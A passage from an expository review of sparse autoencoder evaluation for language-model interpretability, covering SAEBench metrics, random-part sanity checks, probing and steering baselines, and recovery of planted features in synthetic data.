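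He then scored SAEs at intervals during training. With 500 features removed, SCR and TPP scores fell as training continued, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. The same SAEs' reconstruction improved, which is good evidence against those tests.

The most useful check for someone choosing an SAE compared four similar Matryoshka designs, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the designs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, including probing with one feature, a different design scored best for each seed. The measures' rankings of these similar SAEs were also almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for a set of very different SAEs. The labelled metrics for VAEs agreed much better, at 0.67.

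A small difference in one of these scores is therefore weak evidence that one SAE is better than the other. The version of sparse probing that did best in the audit, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of five, so part of the noise probably comes from testing too few concepts.

### SAEs with random parts

Another control keeps the trained language model but limits what the SAE can learn. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. They froze the decoder directions at their random starting values in one version and did the same to the encoder weights in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

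| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Explanation score | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Probing with one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The first row is for JumpReLU SAEs. The others are for BatchTopK SAEs, which choose the strongest features across a batch of inputs instead of for each input separately. The number of active features also differs between rows.

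Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, so good scores on these measures don't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. This is convincing for probing, where completely random decoder directions did as well as trained ones. With tens of thousands of features, some will match a given concept by chance. Karvonen and colleagues had found a score of about 0.65 for the same layer when they probed individual activations without any SAE, so the scores span a narrow range.

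The conclusion is weaker for the other measures because it depends mostly on the soft-frozen version, in which training can still turn each direction up to 37 degrees from its random start (a cosine of 0.8). A random direction starts about 90 degrees from any given concept, so it can end up 53 degrees away, a cosine of 0.6. The closest of 73,728 random directions can reach a cosine of about 0.67, almost the 0.7 threshold that researchers use to match features across seeds. The completely frozen versions, which are a stricter control, did clearly worse on explained variance and RAVEL. Learning the directions therefore improves those two scores, though the scores can't show that the learned features are correct.

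The researchers also read example texts for some of the best-scoring features. Even SAEs with random parts had features that seemed to have abstract meanings, such as words for kindness or phrases about deadlines. So reading examples by hand was no stricter a test than the automated score.

### Probing and steering against simple baselines

Controls show whether a test can detect learning, but judging whether SAEs are useful requires baselines. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers built on SAE features with logistic regression on the raw activations. As Chanin summarises the results, the SAE classifiers did worse when training data were scarce, when the labels contained errors, and when the test data differed from the training data. One would expect SAEs to help in these conditions, because they have already learned their features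 from large amounts of unlabelled text.

This result counts against using an SAE to detect a concept that one can already name and label. It is weaker evidence against the features themselves, since logistic regression can use every activation and tune the direction to the task. It also doesn't test the main reason for using SAEs, which is to find concepts that nobody has thought to label.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests steering by pairing instructions with concepts. An answer should follow the instruction while bringing in the concept. Simple baselines beat the SAEs, including asking for the concept in the prompt and steering with the difference in means, a direction computed as the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. Chanin also cites a 2025 report from Google DeepMind that reached similar conclusions on a safety-related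 probing task.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. When they used a supervised procedure to choose and label features, the SAEs did almost as well on AxBench as its reference LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of extra weights. The original failure was therefore at least partly due to poorly chosen or poorly labelled features, not to the SAE's directions. But the procedure needs labelled examples of the concept, which could also be used to compute a difference in means. The result shows that an SAE can contain good steering directions, but not that they can be found without labels.

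### Planted features

The closest thing to a labelled metric for SAEs is the recovery of planted features. Choi and colleagues used it to check agreement between seeds as a score, and other studies have used it to check other scores.

Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and sparsity. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered three of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

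Explained variance was therefore a poor guide to recovery. The TopK result also shows that the data contained enough information to find the features when they were equally common, so the other designs' failures in that case came from the designs themselves or their training.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses more realistic artificial data. It has 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions, many of them arranged in hierarchies, so that a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. Some features are far more common than others, and some tend to occur together. The SAEs have only 4,096 features, because real SAEs probably also have fewer features than the language model has concepts.

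The best SAE, a Matryoshka design, reached an F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting its planted features. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and is 1 for a perfect detector. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 0.974. SAEs do worse than supervised classifiers even when every concept is a single direction, so at least some of their shortfall on real language models probably comes from the SAEs themselves.

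The Matryoshka SAE recovered the planted directions best but reconstructed poorly, as it had in SAEBench. This support for the SAEBench result is useful because the Matryoshka SAE's good scores there came partly from SCR and TPP. Matching Pursuit, which picks its active features one after another, reconstructed best but recovered the planted directions poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made those directions overlap more, Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved and its recovery got worse.

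Chanin used the same artificial data to check three of the SAEBench tests. He trained 35 SAEs of five designs at seven sparsity levels and built versions of each test around the planted features. He then compared the test scores with recovery, the average cosine similarity between matched planted and learned directions. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Test | Few features | More | Most |
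|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16 features) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 removed) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 removed) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP on features the SAE is too small to learn | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Sparse probing tracked recovery best, but with 16 features almost every SAE scored above 0.99, so the scores barely distinguished good SAEs from better ones. SCR with many features removed gave better SAEs lower scores. Even with ten removed, it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the planted features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. A low SCR or TPP score is therefore weak evidence against an SAE, and Chanin advises against using either test.

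The correlations pool SAEs of different designs and sparsity, so they don't show whether probing could identify the best of several SAEs trained with different seeds at one setting. The check on artificial data also depends on assumptions about what real concepts look like. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some concepts may not be single directions and that nobody knows how many features a language model has. An SAE that fails on artificial data probably has a real weakness, but one that succeeds may still fail on a language model.

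Explanation scores can't be checked with planted features, because those features come with no text to describe. Board games allow a related check, since the position of every piece is a known label and the activations come from a real network. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which SAEs applied to chess games extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained transformer than from a random one. A score based on true labels therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one, which explanation scores failed to do on text. Heap and colleagues warn, however, that chess may differ from language. Sparse methods suit rare features such as the word "serendipitous", but useful chess concepts such as a knight fork need not be rare.
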